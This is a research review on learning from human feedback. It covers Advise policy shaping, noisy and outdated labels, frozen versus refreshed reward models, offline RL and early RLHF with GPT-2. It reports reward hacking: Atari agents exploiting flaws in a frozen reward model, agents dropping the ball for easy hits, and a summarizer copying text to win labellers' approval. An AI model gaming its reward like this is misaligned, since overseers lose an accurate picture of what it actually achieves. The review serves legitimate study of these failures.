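Several later methods build on Advise, which converts $\Delta$, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels an action has received, into a probability that the action is good. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced Advise in *Policy Shaping* (2013). They assume that the trainer knows the right answer but that each label is correct only with probability $C$, which they call the consistency of the feedback.

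Suppose the agent starts with even odds that an action is right. The trainer approves of a right action with probability $C$ and of a wrong one with probability $1-C$, so each approval multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$ and each disapproval divides them by the same number. After $\Delta$ net approvals, the odds are $(C/(1-C))^{\Delta}$ to 1, which is equivalent to the Advise formula.

| Assumed accuracy $C$ | One approval multiplies the odds by | Probability at $\Delta = 1$ | Probability at $\Delta = 3$ | Probability at $\Delta = 4$ |
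|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 99.86% | 99.98% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 70% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 77.1% | 83.5% |

After three net approvals, the agent is therefore almost certain if it assumes the trainer is right 90% of the time, but still quite unsure if it assumes 60%. At $C = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, so the probability stays at 50% whatever the trainer does.

The agent also uses its own experience to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. It keeps a range of plausible values for each action, repeatedly draws one value from every range, and counts how often each action comes out highest. To combine this estimate with the probability based on feedback, Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one right action, so praise for one action counts against the others. Suppose the delivery robot's experience gives the atrium an 80% chance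 of being the better route and the service corridor 20%, but the supervisor has approved of the corridor three times. With $C = 0.6$, the robot still slightly prefers the atrium, choosing it 54% of the time. With $C = 0.9$, it takes the corridor more than 99% of the time.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A program acted as the trainer, so they could set how often it gave labels and how often the labels were correct. They compared Advise with three methods that first turn labels into numerical rewards. When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise earned the most reward over 300 games. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as an agent without feedback, while some of the other methods did much worse.

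Advise had an advantage in these tests because it received the true value of $C$. In a separate test, the program was right 80% of the time and the researchers gave Advise other values of $C$. Setting $C$ to 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. Setting it to 1 sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. At $C = 1$, one mistaken disapproval rules out a good action until an approval cancels it.

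### Ten old approvals and six new objections

Suppose the supervisor approved of the atrium ten times before the building's managers closed it for repairs, and has disapproved of it six times since. Old and new labels count equally, so the tally is $\Delta = 4$. With $C = 0.9$, the odds that the atrium is right are 6,561 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. The robot will keep heading for the atrium unless its own experience gives stronger evidence against it.

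The labels contain signs that something has changed. A trainer who is right 90% of the time would make six or more mistakes in 16 labels about once in 300 times. If exactly six mistakes fell at random among the 16 labels, the chance that they would be the last six is 1 in 8,008. Advise uses neither sign, because $C$ is set in advance and the tally doesn't record the order of the labels.

Estimating $C$ from the labels would not by itself solve the problem. If the robot treated the majority verdict as true, it would conclude that the supervisor was right in 10 cases out of 16 and set $C$ to 0.625. The atrium's probability would fall to 89%, so the robot would still favour a closed route. A lower $C$ makes the robot trust all her labels less, including the six that are correct today. Griffith and colleagues suggest estimating $C$ during learning because a fixed value may not suit real people.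 Here, the estimate would have to separate her recent labels from her old ones.

A simple remedy, which they did not test, is to shrink all earlier labels by 20% whenever a new one arrives. The same 16 labels then give $\Delta \approx -2.5$, and the atrium's probability drops to about 0.4%. But $\Delta$ can then never exceed 5, however often the supervisor approves. Four disapprovals in a row will always turn it negative, so a supervisor who is distracted for four trips could overturn a year of sound labels.

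The three rival methods do reduce the influence of feedback about an action at every step that brings no new feedback about it. But the right rate of reduction depends on how long the task takes to learn. In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, the settings that had worked in the small version made feedback almost useless to these methods, while an agent using Advise still learned faster than one without feedback.

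### Labels from people

The formula also assumes that a trainer's mistakes are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If a person wrongly believes that an action is good and approves of it ten times, an agent that assumes the person is only 70% accurate will count each approval as separate evidence and put the odds that the action is good at almost 4,800 to 1.

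Even so, Advise worked well with people. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers and a program label the same recorded games of Pac-Man. The program checked each move against one policy that always won. Agents then trained on the labels with $C = 0.7$. Over 1,000 games on one board, agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the program's labels and 462 with the volunteers' labels. On another board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The program had criticised good moves that differed from its own winning policy, whereas people could approve of several ways to win.

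The volunteers finished labelling before the agents began, so this feedback was fixed, and it was enough to speed up learning. The labels could not go out of date because neither the game nor its goal changed. The volunteers also never saw the agents that learned from them. A live trainer might praise a mediocre move while it is an improvement for the agent and criticise it later, as in the experiments on feedback that shifts with the learner. Advise would add those labels into one tally, with the same result as for the closed atrium.

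Praise that only fades does less harm. Under TAMER, a weaker rating can lower the predicted value of a good action, but under Advise, a trainer who stops praising does not change the tally. The volunteers stayed silent on about 30% of moves, and agents learned better when they counted silence as approval. This was true even when volunteers had been told that the agent would take silence as criticism. Cederborg and colleagues caution that the recorded moves were much better than random ones, so approving of all of them would have helped anyway.

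A person's accuracy also depends on the kind of advice the agent asks for. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* compared ten people who rated an agent's past actions with ten who suggested its next action. Those who suggested actions were more accurate, gave more advice per attempt and kept helping for longer. A value of $C$ measured with one kind of advice may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same supervisor.

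### How much to obey

An agent with no estimate of its adviser's reliability can limit the harm from bad advice by ignoring some advice at random. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way. The robot gained one point for finishing and lost one point for an error, such as picking up the cup while holding the sponge, which also ended the attempt. The adviser was another program that had already learned the task.

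The researchers varied how often advice came, how often it made sense in the current state (its consistency), and how often the learner obeyed it. They trained 100 learners for each combination. Learners that obeyed 25% of the time did much better than fully obedient ones when advice was inconsistent, but worse when it was consistent. With perfect advice, even learners that obeyed 25% of the time far outperformed those without an adviser.

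Advice helped only when it was very accurate. With advice on a quarter of the steps, learners whose adviser was right 80% of the time did about as well as those that learned alone, while 95% accuracy worked almost as well as perfect advice. If an attempt takes 15 steps and advice is this frequent, a learner that always obeys will avoid following any wrong advice in 46% of attempts when the adviser is 80% accurate, and in 83% when the adviser is 95% accurate. With a 25% accurate adviser, it will do so in only 4% of attempts, compared with 49% for a learner that obeys a quarter of the time. More frequent advice brought little improvement, and at 75% accuracy it slightly lowered the reward.

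These thresholds come from a task in which one mistake can end an attempt. A robot that loses only a few metres from a wrong turn could tolerate worse advice. Obedience is also a crude control because the learner ignores good and bad advice at the same rate. If the adviser's accuracy fell from 95% to 25% during training, the best obedience level would change from high to low, but the learner in this experiment had no way to adjust it. Cruz and colleagues propose that future learners obey less as they gain experience and more again if their rewards drop in unfamiliar situations.

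Cruz and colleagues suggest picking the adviser whose experience is spread most evenly across states. Their highest-scoring program earned 333 points over its training, but it had practised mainly one short sequence of moves and gave poor advice elsewhere. Learners earned more when advised by a program that had totalled −13 points but had tried both available routes about equally often. An expert's advice can therefore be sound on her usual route and become unreliable as soon as the learner leaves it, even though she has not changed.

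### Working out which advice is wrong

A single accuracy figure doesn't show such differences between states. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, sets out a framework for comparing how methods deal with imperfect teachers and proposes a new algorithm. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) describes an algorithm that estimates which combinations of state and action receive incorrect feedback. The delivery robot could use such estimates to learn that its supervisor's labels are sound on the ground floor and wrong on the third. It would also have to let the estimates change over time to catch advice that was once good. The supervisor's approval of the atrium was correct before the repairs, so the junction and action alone don't show that it is now wrong.

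Like stored advice, such estimates have to carry over to similar states if a robot works from continuous sensor readings. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz therefore trained a neural network to generalize from the labels. They treated whether an action is correct as a hidden fact, and each label as a noisy reading of it. For example, if an action has a 90% chance of being right and the trainer is 80% accurate, the trainer should approve 74% of the time, so occasional disapproval is expected. In simulated tests, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average across several settings. But a model of this kind can recognise outdated labels only if it allows the hidden fact to change. Otherwise, it will treat a trainer's change of mind as more noise.

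Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, use two other signals. Their agent learns to find an object in a maze in a copy of the game Minecraft. At each step it takes a random action, follows its own neural network or asks the adviser. It decides whether to ask partly from its own confidence, which it measures by the network's loss $\ell$, the size of its recent prediction errors. The probability of asking is

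$$p = \frac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{2}\ln(\ell/\ell_{\max})}$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest loss so far. The probability is 100% when the loss is at its peak, 46% when it has fallen to a tenth of the peak and 30% when it has fallen to a hundredth.

An advantage of this rule over a fixed schedule is that the agent would probably ask for advice more often if someone rebuilt the maze, because the network's predictions would fail and its loss would rise. But the loss measures only what the agent doesn't know, so an uncertain agent would consult an adviser with an outdated map of the maze as often as one with a current map. A low loss also doesn't prove that the policy is good, because a network can learn to predict the results of a bad policy accurately.

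The other signal is whether the adviser agrees with the network. The agent keeps a running probability of trusting the adviser, which rises by about 0.4% when her suggestion matches the network's choice and falls by about 0.2% when it doesn't, with a further 0.1% adjustment towards one half. This could expose outdated advice, because a network that had learned a better route would disagree with the old suggestions. However, the probability would fall slowly, taking about 230 consecutive disagreements to drop from 100% to 50%. The agent would also lose trust in an adviser who was right about a change that the network hadn't yet learned, because disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

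Accurate advice from a program helped the agent learn a difficult maze faster and more reliably, but didn't help in an easy one. When the program's answers were no better than chance, the agent did about as well as one without an adviser. Checking for agreement slightly slowed learning when advice was accurate, and seemed to cancel the benefit of advice as accuracy fell, so Lin and colleagues call its value unclear. The program made mistakes at random and its accuracy stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could notice an adviser getting worse.

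### Asking people for easier judgements

If people often choose the wrong action, a developer can ask them for judgements that they are more likely to get right. One method uses this approach for shared autonomy, in which a person and a learning agent take turns at the controls. The person usually has to watch the agent constantly, take over when it gets into trouble and show it what to do, but she may react too late or drive badly herself.

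In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan added a second program, the gating agent, which decides when to hand the controls to a human driver. She says whether the handover was necessary, drives for a few steps, and then says whether she did better than last time. The gating agent learns from these two judgements. The driving agent receives a penalty of −1 for the action just before each handover, so it learns to avoid actions that lead to one rather than to copy her driving.

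Xue and colleagues don't estimate how reliable the person is. They assume that her judgements are accurate, on the grounds that comparing two attempts is easier than making a perfect one. They prove that the shared driving during training is at least as good as the better of the two drivers alone, less a term of

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the reward model learned from her comparisons. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, this term is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, no policy can earn a discounted total above 100, so the guarantee is empty unless the reward model's error is always below 0.005.

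In the first set of experiments, neural networks with different levels of skill stood in for the person controlling three simulated walking robots. Averaged over skill levels, agent-gated shared autonomy scored highest on all three. It beat the next best method, RLIF, by 94 to 92 on one robot and 118 to 83 on another. With the least skilled network on that second robot, RLIF was ahead by about one point, well within the variation between runs. The researchers calculated the simulated person's judgements from the robots' true rewards and from value estimates. They therefore tested how well the method coped with poor control but not with poor judgement, which the method assumes does not occur.

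They also trained cars in a driving simulator with students who had little or no experience of it, adding random delays to make the controls harder to use. The cars completed 40% of test drives on new roads, compared with 19% for RLIF. The students were involved in about 40% of the training steps instead of all of them, and reported having to concentrate much less. The cars had 5.8 safety violations per test drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF, though a car that gets further has more opportunities to crash.

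New judgements arrive throughout training, so the gating agent can learn that the car no longer needs help on a stretch of road. But both agents also store past experience and keep learning from it. A penalty given when the car couldn't recover from a sharp turn stays in storage after the car has learned to recover, and the method has no step for removing it.

### Adapting to a new preference

Sometimes the developer already knows that the old guidance no longer applies, and the agent only has to adapt to the new guidance. *CueLearner* does this with corrections such as "more to the left", so the trainer only needs to know which way to change the angle, not its exact value. A neural network learns to predict these corrections and applies them repeatedly to the action the original policy proposes, until the changes become very small or it reaches a limit. The original policy does not change.

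In one simulation, a walking robot at first went around obstacles on the left as often as on the right. After about 500 corrections favouring one side, it chose that side 96% of the time and still reached its goal in 83% of runs, compared with 80% before. It isn't clear whether a person or a program gave these corrections, though programs gave them in most of the other tests. The researchers themselves labelled 500 actions in under 40 minutes to help train a robot from scratch, which suggests that the amount of feedback is manageable.

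Corrections also helped after the robot's distance sensor was rotated by 15 degrees, which cut the success rate from 93% to 72%. With 500 corrections, it rose to 82%. Corrections didn't help in a building very different from the one in which the robot had trained. When direction changes of up to 60 degrees were allowed, success fell slightly, from 68% to 65%. When any change of direction was allowed, it fell to 61%, and collisions rose from 4% to 21% of runs. A route-planning program with the same freedom reached 93%, so better actions were available, but the network hadn't learned them from the corrections.

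CueLearner cannot detect a change of preference, so someone has to notice it and collect new corrections. If the user changes her mind again, the corrections already collected will conflict with the newer ones. Suppose 500 corrections are "more to the left" and 500 later ones, for the same situations and actions, are "more to the right". The network minimises squared error, so if it trained on all 1,000 it would predict their average, which is no correction. The developer would have to discard the first 500 or give them less weight.

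## Fixed and refreshed reward models in games and simulated robots

An agent whose only reward comes from a reward model can't tell from its own experience when that model is wrong. New human judgements can correct the model during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested training without new judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

### Asking throughout training

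The method runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts and learns from the reward model's scores. In the second, a program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or skips the pair. The third refits the reward model to these comparisons. The agent starts with a random policy and never sees the true reward.

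People needed three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Most requests for human comparisons come early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show the untrained policy. After that, the rate of requests falls in proportion to $2/(T+2)$, where $T$ is the number of steps so far in millions, so it drops to half its initial value after two million steps and a fifth after eight million. In the Atari games, the reward model also learns only from the latest 3,000 labels, which gives newer behaviour more weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it has dropped the oldest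 2,500.

### Asking everything at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training. This version had fresh samples with fixed labels, because the policy kept producing new behaviour after the labelling stopped. The labels came from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. The robot tasks used 700 labels and five runs. The Atari games used three runs and 5,500 labels, or 5,000 in the version with early labels.

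This version did poorly. In Pong, a game like table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent visits different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one clip in 20 shows a lost point and one in 2,000 shows a point won. Then 5,000 comparisons of two clips each would include about 500 lost points and five points won. From these, a reward model can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good, and an agent that never misses would get no extra reward for scoring.

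The researchers concluded that human feedback in general has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because all the fixed labels described an untrained agent, which is about the worst coverage a developer could choose. The labels were also synthetic, which rules out human error as the cause of the failure but means the experiment did not test the effects of tired trainers or shifting standards.

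Another objection is that the agents may have failed because they had no KL penalty, which can stop a policy from moving toward behaviour that the reward model overrates, as the calculation in the theory section showed. The algorithm for the robot tasks limited the size of each policy update, but many small updates can still change a policy a lot. However, staying close to the starting policy would not have helped these agents much, because they started out acting at random. A language model can already write competently when RLHF begins, so it loses much less by staying close to its starting policy. Experiments with language models have tested fixed labels with the penalty in place.

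### Freezing a reward model after good play

A fairer test of fixed labels would use a reward model that has also learned from skilled behaviour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran such a test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first learned to imitate an expert's recorded play, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that kept receiving new comparisons, 6,800 in all. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

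The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with live labels in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though having a complete reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

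Loopholes also appeared during live training, and the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose. But once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and received unfavourable labels. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. The frozen model had been good enough for the agent it was trained with, but a new agent learns differently and can reach behaviour that the first one never tried.

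The clips may add to the problem, because a label on a 1.7-second clip doesn't show which moment made it better. The reward model may therefore give reward slightly too early or too late. If it rewards standing next to a key as well as picking it up, an agent can get reward by just standing there. Ibarz and colleagues found that reward models matched the true score less closely over short intervals than over long ones, and linked this to the loopholes.

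The other six games had no such collapse, so a frozen reward model doesn't always fail. Live feedback wasn't enough by itself in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where agents without the expert's recordings made no progress however many labels they received. These games give points so rarely that most pairs of clips show no points, and comparing two such clips gives the reward model no information about the score. The recordings, which are fixed guidance, took the agents to places where live feedback became useful.

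In the racing game Enduro, the same kind of recording lowered scores because the agents became better than the expert, who averaged 641 points. Agents trained with 6,800 labels and no recordings reached about 1,600, while those that also had recordings and extra labels preferring the expert's clips reached about 1,200. When the researchers gradually stopped rewarding agents for copying the expert, scores improved in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

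### When people keep rewarding the wrong thing

Most of these experiments used a program to judge the agent's behavior. When Ibarz and colleagues used people instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the person cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference and sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive.

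People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They may have hoped to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating fruitless moves that had earned approval.

These labels arrived about every six hours throughout training, and the faults remained. New labels can correct a reward model that has misunderstood the person, but they can't help when the person keeps approving behaviour that defeats her own aim. People also made random mistakes on 5% to 10% of the comparisons. In tests with simulated mistakes, mistakes at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

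### Choosing questions by disagreement

When labels are scarce, it seems sensible to ask people about the clips that would improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used each to predict the chance that a person would prefer the first clip in a pair. A pair with predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% was a better candidate than one with three predictions of about 50%. They considered ten candidate pairs for each one they showed to a person, favouring those with the most varied predictions.

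In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's training, so they chose clips at random.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many newer methods store the agent's past behaviour and learn from it repeatedly, which saves time in the simulator. They also draw clips for comparison from this store, so people may spend their time judging behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Suppose the delivery robot has 1,000 recorded trips, of which the latest 100 reflect its current policy. If a program draws two trips at random, there is an 81% chance that both are old and a 1% chance that both are recent. The supervisor's answers may be accurate and may improve the reward model overall, but most won't help the robot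 choose between the routes it now takes.

Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. In three simulated walking and running tasks, they found that the current policy was unlikely to produce the actions in the clips selected by PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021. When PEBBLE chose clips only from recent behaviour, the probability rose and the agents learned substantially better.

Misalignment doesn't explain why choosing clips by disagreement failed in the earlier Atari experiments, because both methods already took their clips from recent behaviour. Perhaps the reward models disagreed most about odd clips that had little to do with playing well.

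### Asking about what the agent does now

The main remedy is to choose clips at random from the agent's latest runs, usually the last ten. Hu and colleagues did this and also drew half of each training batch from the same runs, so that the agent trained where the reward model was most accurate. They trained the reward model on 20 shorter excerpts of each labelled pair. A program with access to the true reward labelled the pairs.

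| Task and number of labels | Trained on true reward | PEBBLE | Hu and colleagues' full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 60 | 949 | 205 | 672 |
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 949 | 389 | 803 |
| Two-legged walking, 150 | 949 | 571 | 862 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 812 | 521 | 653 |
| Four-legged walking, 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 670 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 100% success | 80% | 84% |

The two-legged robot scored higher with 60 labels than it did under PEBBLE with 150. The evidence from the last two tasks is weak because results varied widely over the five runs. In four-legged walking, for example, the standard deviation was about 300 points for both methods. The scores also reflect the combined effect of all three changes. Learning curves for separate versions show that choosing recent clips helped, but worked best when the agent also practised on recent behaviour.

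Hu and colleagues also tried taking 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store, in case older behaviour contained something worth learning. This lowered performance. Their argument for concentrating on recent behaviour is a simple bound on the error in the agent's value estimates:

$$\text{average value error} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is the error the agent adds when it estimates values from the predicted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can contribute up to one point. Errors on states and actions that the policy never visits don't affect $\epsilon$.

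But the bound applies only to the current policy, and the next policy may visit other states. Reward models therefore need new labels on recent behaviour for as long as the policy is changing. In some four-legged tasks, agents trained on a reward model at first learned faster than those trained on the true reward, then stalled after the labels stopped. With more labels, spread throughout training, they often stayed ahead for longer, and in four-legged running they finished with a higher score. This comparison changed both the number and the timing of the labels, so it doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

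### Fixed labels that nearly match written rewards

In all of these experiments, the agent could act in its environment and so move away from the behaviour that people had labelled. Offline reinforcement learning prevents this by training the policy only on recorded behaviour. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed labels in this setting. About 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics compared recorded clips. A reward model trained on their choices then scored the recordings, and standard offline algorithms learned policies from the scored recordings.

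Agents trained on the fixed labels often did nearly as well as agents trained on rewards written by experts. In three driving tasks, agents trained on the workers' labels succeeded in 71% of attempts on average, compared with 70% for agents trained on a reward that combined eight hand-designed factors. In Pong, agents trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 18.6 out of a possible 21, compared with 14.5 for agents trained on the game's own score. The recordings came from a partly trained player, so the workers could see points won as well as lost, unlike the program that judged an untrained player in 2017.

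Results for simulated walking and running depended on the recordings. The table shows scores for the algorithms IQL, CQL and TD3BC, averaged over three robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Each cell gives the score with the written reward, then the score with the workers' labels and the more elaborate of two reward models.

| Source of the recordings | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
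|---|---|---|---|
| One partly trained agent | 66 / 63 | 62 / 61 | 63 / 77 |
| A partly trained agent and an expert | 105 / 104 | 101 / 74 | 101 / 94 |
| Everything an agent did while learning | 75 / 40 | 71 / 32 | 64 / 44 |

The loss from fixed labels was largest in the last row, where the recordings ranged from clumsy early attempts to fairly good ones. Each score comes from only three runs, and some individual results vary widely. With CQL and the simpler reward model, a hopping robot scored 95 when trained with the written reward and 2 when trained with the workers' labels. It also scored 2 with labels from a program that made no mistakes, so the workers' mistakes can't explain the low score.

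### The survival instinct

The labels may have contributed less to the good results in the other rows than it appears. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many benchmark datasets, offline agents can learn safe and effective policies even when the reward is zero everywhere or is the true reward with its sign reversed. They attribute this to pessimistic algorithms combined with recordings that cover a limited, favourable part of what an agent could do.

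Suppose a walking robot's recordings end whenever it falls, and a pessimistic algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every step beyond the recordings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, falling immediately is worth −100, and falling after 100 steps is worth about −37. If every recorded step has a reward of zero, walking forever is worth 0, so the robot learns to keep walking from the assumed penalty alone.

If walking truly earns 0.5 per step and someone reverses the sign, walking forever is worth −50, which is still better than falling at once. But if the recordings also show the robot standing still, which earns nothing, the robot will stop walking and stand. The wrong reward does no harm only if the behaviour the robot can continue indefinitely without leaving the recordings is good, and the assumed penalty for leaving them outweighs the wrong reward.

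Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions on the recordings, an agent learns a safe and nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given class, even if the class does not include the true reward. They call the agent's incentive to stay within the recordings a "survival instinct". They contrast offline learning with learning by acting in the environment, which is known to be sensitive to errors in the reward. This difference may explain why a frozen reward model could ruin an Atari agent while reversed rewards left many offline agents unharmed.

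The same robustness makes an offline agent slow to respond to correct labels. If the delivery robot is pessimistic and its recordings contain only trips through the atrium, it will still go that way even after a supervisor who now prefers the corridor relabels every trip. To change its route, she would also need recordings of trips through the corridor.

Fixed labels can therefore appear to produce a success on a benchmark that would have happened without them. To guard against this, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the true rewards with zeros or with their average and kept only the tasks in which performance then fell by more than 20%: two mazes, a traffic merge, a simulated kitchen and a running robot with recordings of random behaviour. None of these tasks appears in Yuan and colleagues' results, which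 compare the workers' labels with written rewards but not with a reward of zero. Labels clearly mattered for some of their tasks, since the hopping robot's score fell from 95 to 2 on the same recordings when only the reward changed. For tasks in which all the rewards produced similar scores, the comparison can't show whether good labels or favourable recordings were responsible.

### Pessimism and mistaken labels

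Some pessimism can also help an agent that is still acting and receiving labels. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) keep a second, cautious set of value estimates that considers only past actions still in the agent's memory. A KL penalty then pulls the policy towards the one these estimates favour. The agent recalculates the estimates as it gains experience, so the penalty doesn't tie it to its random starting policy. The usual KL penalty would have done so in the 2017 experiments.

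Bai and colleagues also soften the labels, so that a single choice no longer pushes the reward gap between the two options towards infinity. If the label is 95% instead of 100%, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. They report better results than earlier methods, including PEBBLE, especially with few labels. Their method makes better use of each label, but it doesn't detect outdated labels.

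More recent work on offline control has tested fixed labels that are wrong. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes a method for learning rewards from unreliable comparisons and reports tests on eight recorded datasets for walking robots, a robot arm in a kitchen and a robotic hand, with 10%, 20% or 40% of the human preferences reversed at random. Random reversals are a poor model of outdated labels. If a user always prefers one clip to another, that clip should still win about 60 of 100 comparisons when 40% are reversed. But if she has since changed her mind about the clips, all 100 old labels favour the wrong one.

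## Fixed and refreshed feedback in language models

Fixed labels might work better for language models than they did for untrained Atari agents, because a language model already writes competently when RLHF begins. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of new responses from the effect of new human judgements. They can measure the first by comparing standard RLHF with DPO, and the second by sending new responses back to people to judge.

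### New human labels for summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test of new human judgements at OpenAI. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In two style tasks, the model had to continue a book excerpt either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Paid labellers saw four responses at a time and picked the best.

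In both arrangements, a reward model scored the policy's new responses, and the policy learned from those scores. With fixed labels, people had judged only the original model's responses. With continual feedback, they also judged the current policy's responses throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. The researchers requested labels fastest at the start, scheduling three quarters of the new labels for the first half of training.

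| Task | Labels for each model | How often labellers preferred the model with continual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which report the votes of three labellers on each of 1,024 texts. The introduction gives a higher figure, 71%, for Reddit posts. With either figure, new labels seem to have helped with summaries and made no difference to style.

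The evidence for summaries is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because training the same model twice can give quite different results and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat runs that involved people. In another comparison on Reddit posts, labellers preferred a model trained with 30,000 continually collected labels to one trained with 60,000, by 60% to 40%. More labels should not have made the model worse, so chance can apparently produce a gap almost as large as the one between fixed and continual feedback.

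Ziegler and colleagues suggest that fixed and refreshed feedback performed about equally well on the style tasks because these tasks need so little data. Models trained with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 fixed labels performed about equally well. A language model has already learned to tell cheerful text from gloomy text, so a reward model built on it only has to learn which kind people want. The distinction should still apply after the policy has changed, since a cheerful sentence is much the same whichever model wrote it.

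A summary can leave out the main point, repeat itself or state something false, and a trained summarizer may make different mistakes from the original model. The model also copied more after training with continual feedback. The original model began its summary with the first three words of the source for 1% of Reddit posts and 10% of news articles. The trained model did so for 28% and 78%, and most of its sentences were exact copies. Labeling only the original model's summaries would have covered fewer examples of such copying. The researchers found that the summarizer trained on fixed labels often made inaccurate statements.

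### What the fresh labels taught

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the text supported, compared with six from each source for the original model. But they had wanted a model that could summarize in its own words. Labellers preferred the model's copied sentences to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They liked the first three sentences of the source text even more.

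Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied text because that is a quick way to check accuracy. If so, continual feedback kept rewarding the model for copying, much as the person judging Pong kept rewarding the agent for hitting the ball. Collecting labels during training also made careless labelling harder to catch in time. The reward model might already have learned from a careless worker's answers by the time the labelling company identified that person.

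The company tested its workers by mixing in questions whose answers trusted labellers had already agreed on. These questions used responses from the original model, so they looked like the others at first but became recognisable as the policy changed. A fixed set of test questions therefore went out of date during training. The changing policy also affected an earlier version of the experiment, in which labellers rated responses from 1 to 10. Their ratings drifted as they got used to the policy, which was one of several reasons to prefer comparisons. This drift fits the finding from the virtual dog that people judge behaviour partly against what they have recently seen.

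An accident reported by Ziegler and colleagues shows that live feedback doesn't guarantee supervision. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The labellers couldn't stop the run, and the researchers suggest giving them a way to do so, like the cord that lets a factory worker halt a production line.

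They concluded that fully continual collection was too troublesome because a fault in the labelling, the reward model or the policy could break the whole process. They recommended iterated feedback instead, which would give the company more time to check each batch of labels and let the team test each part separately.

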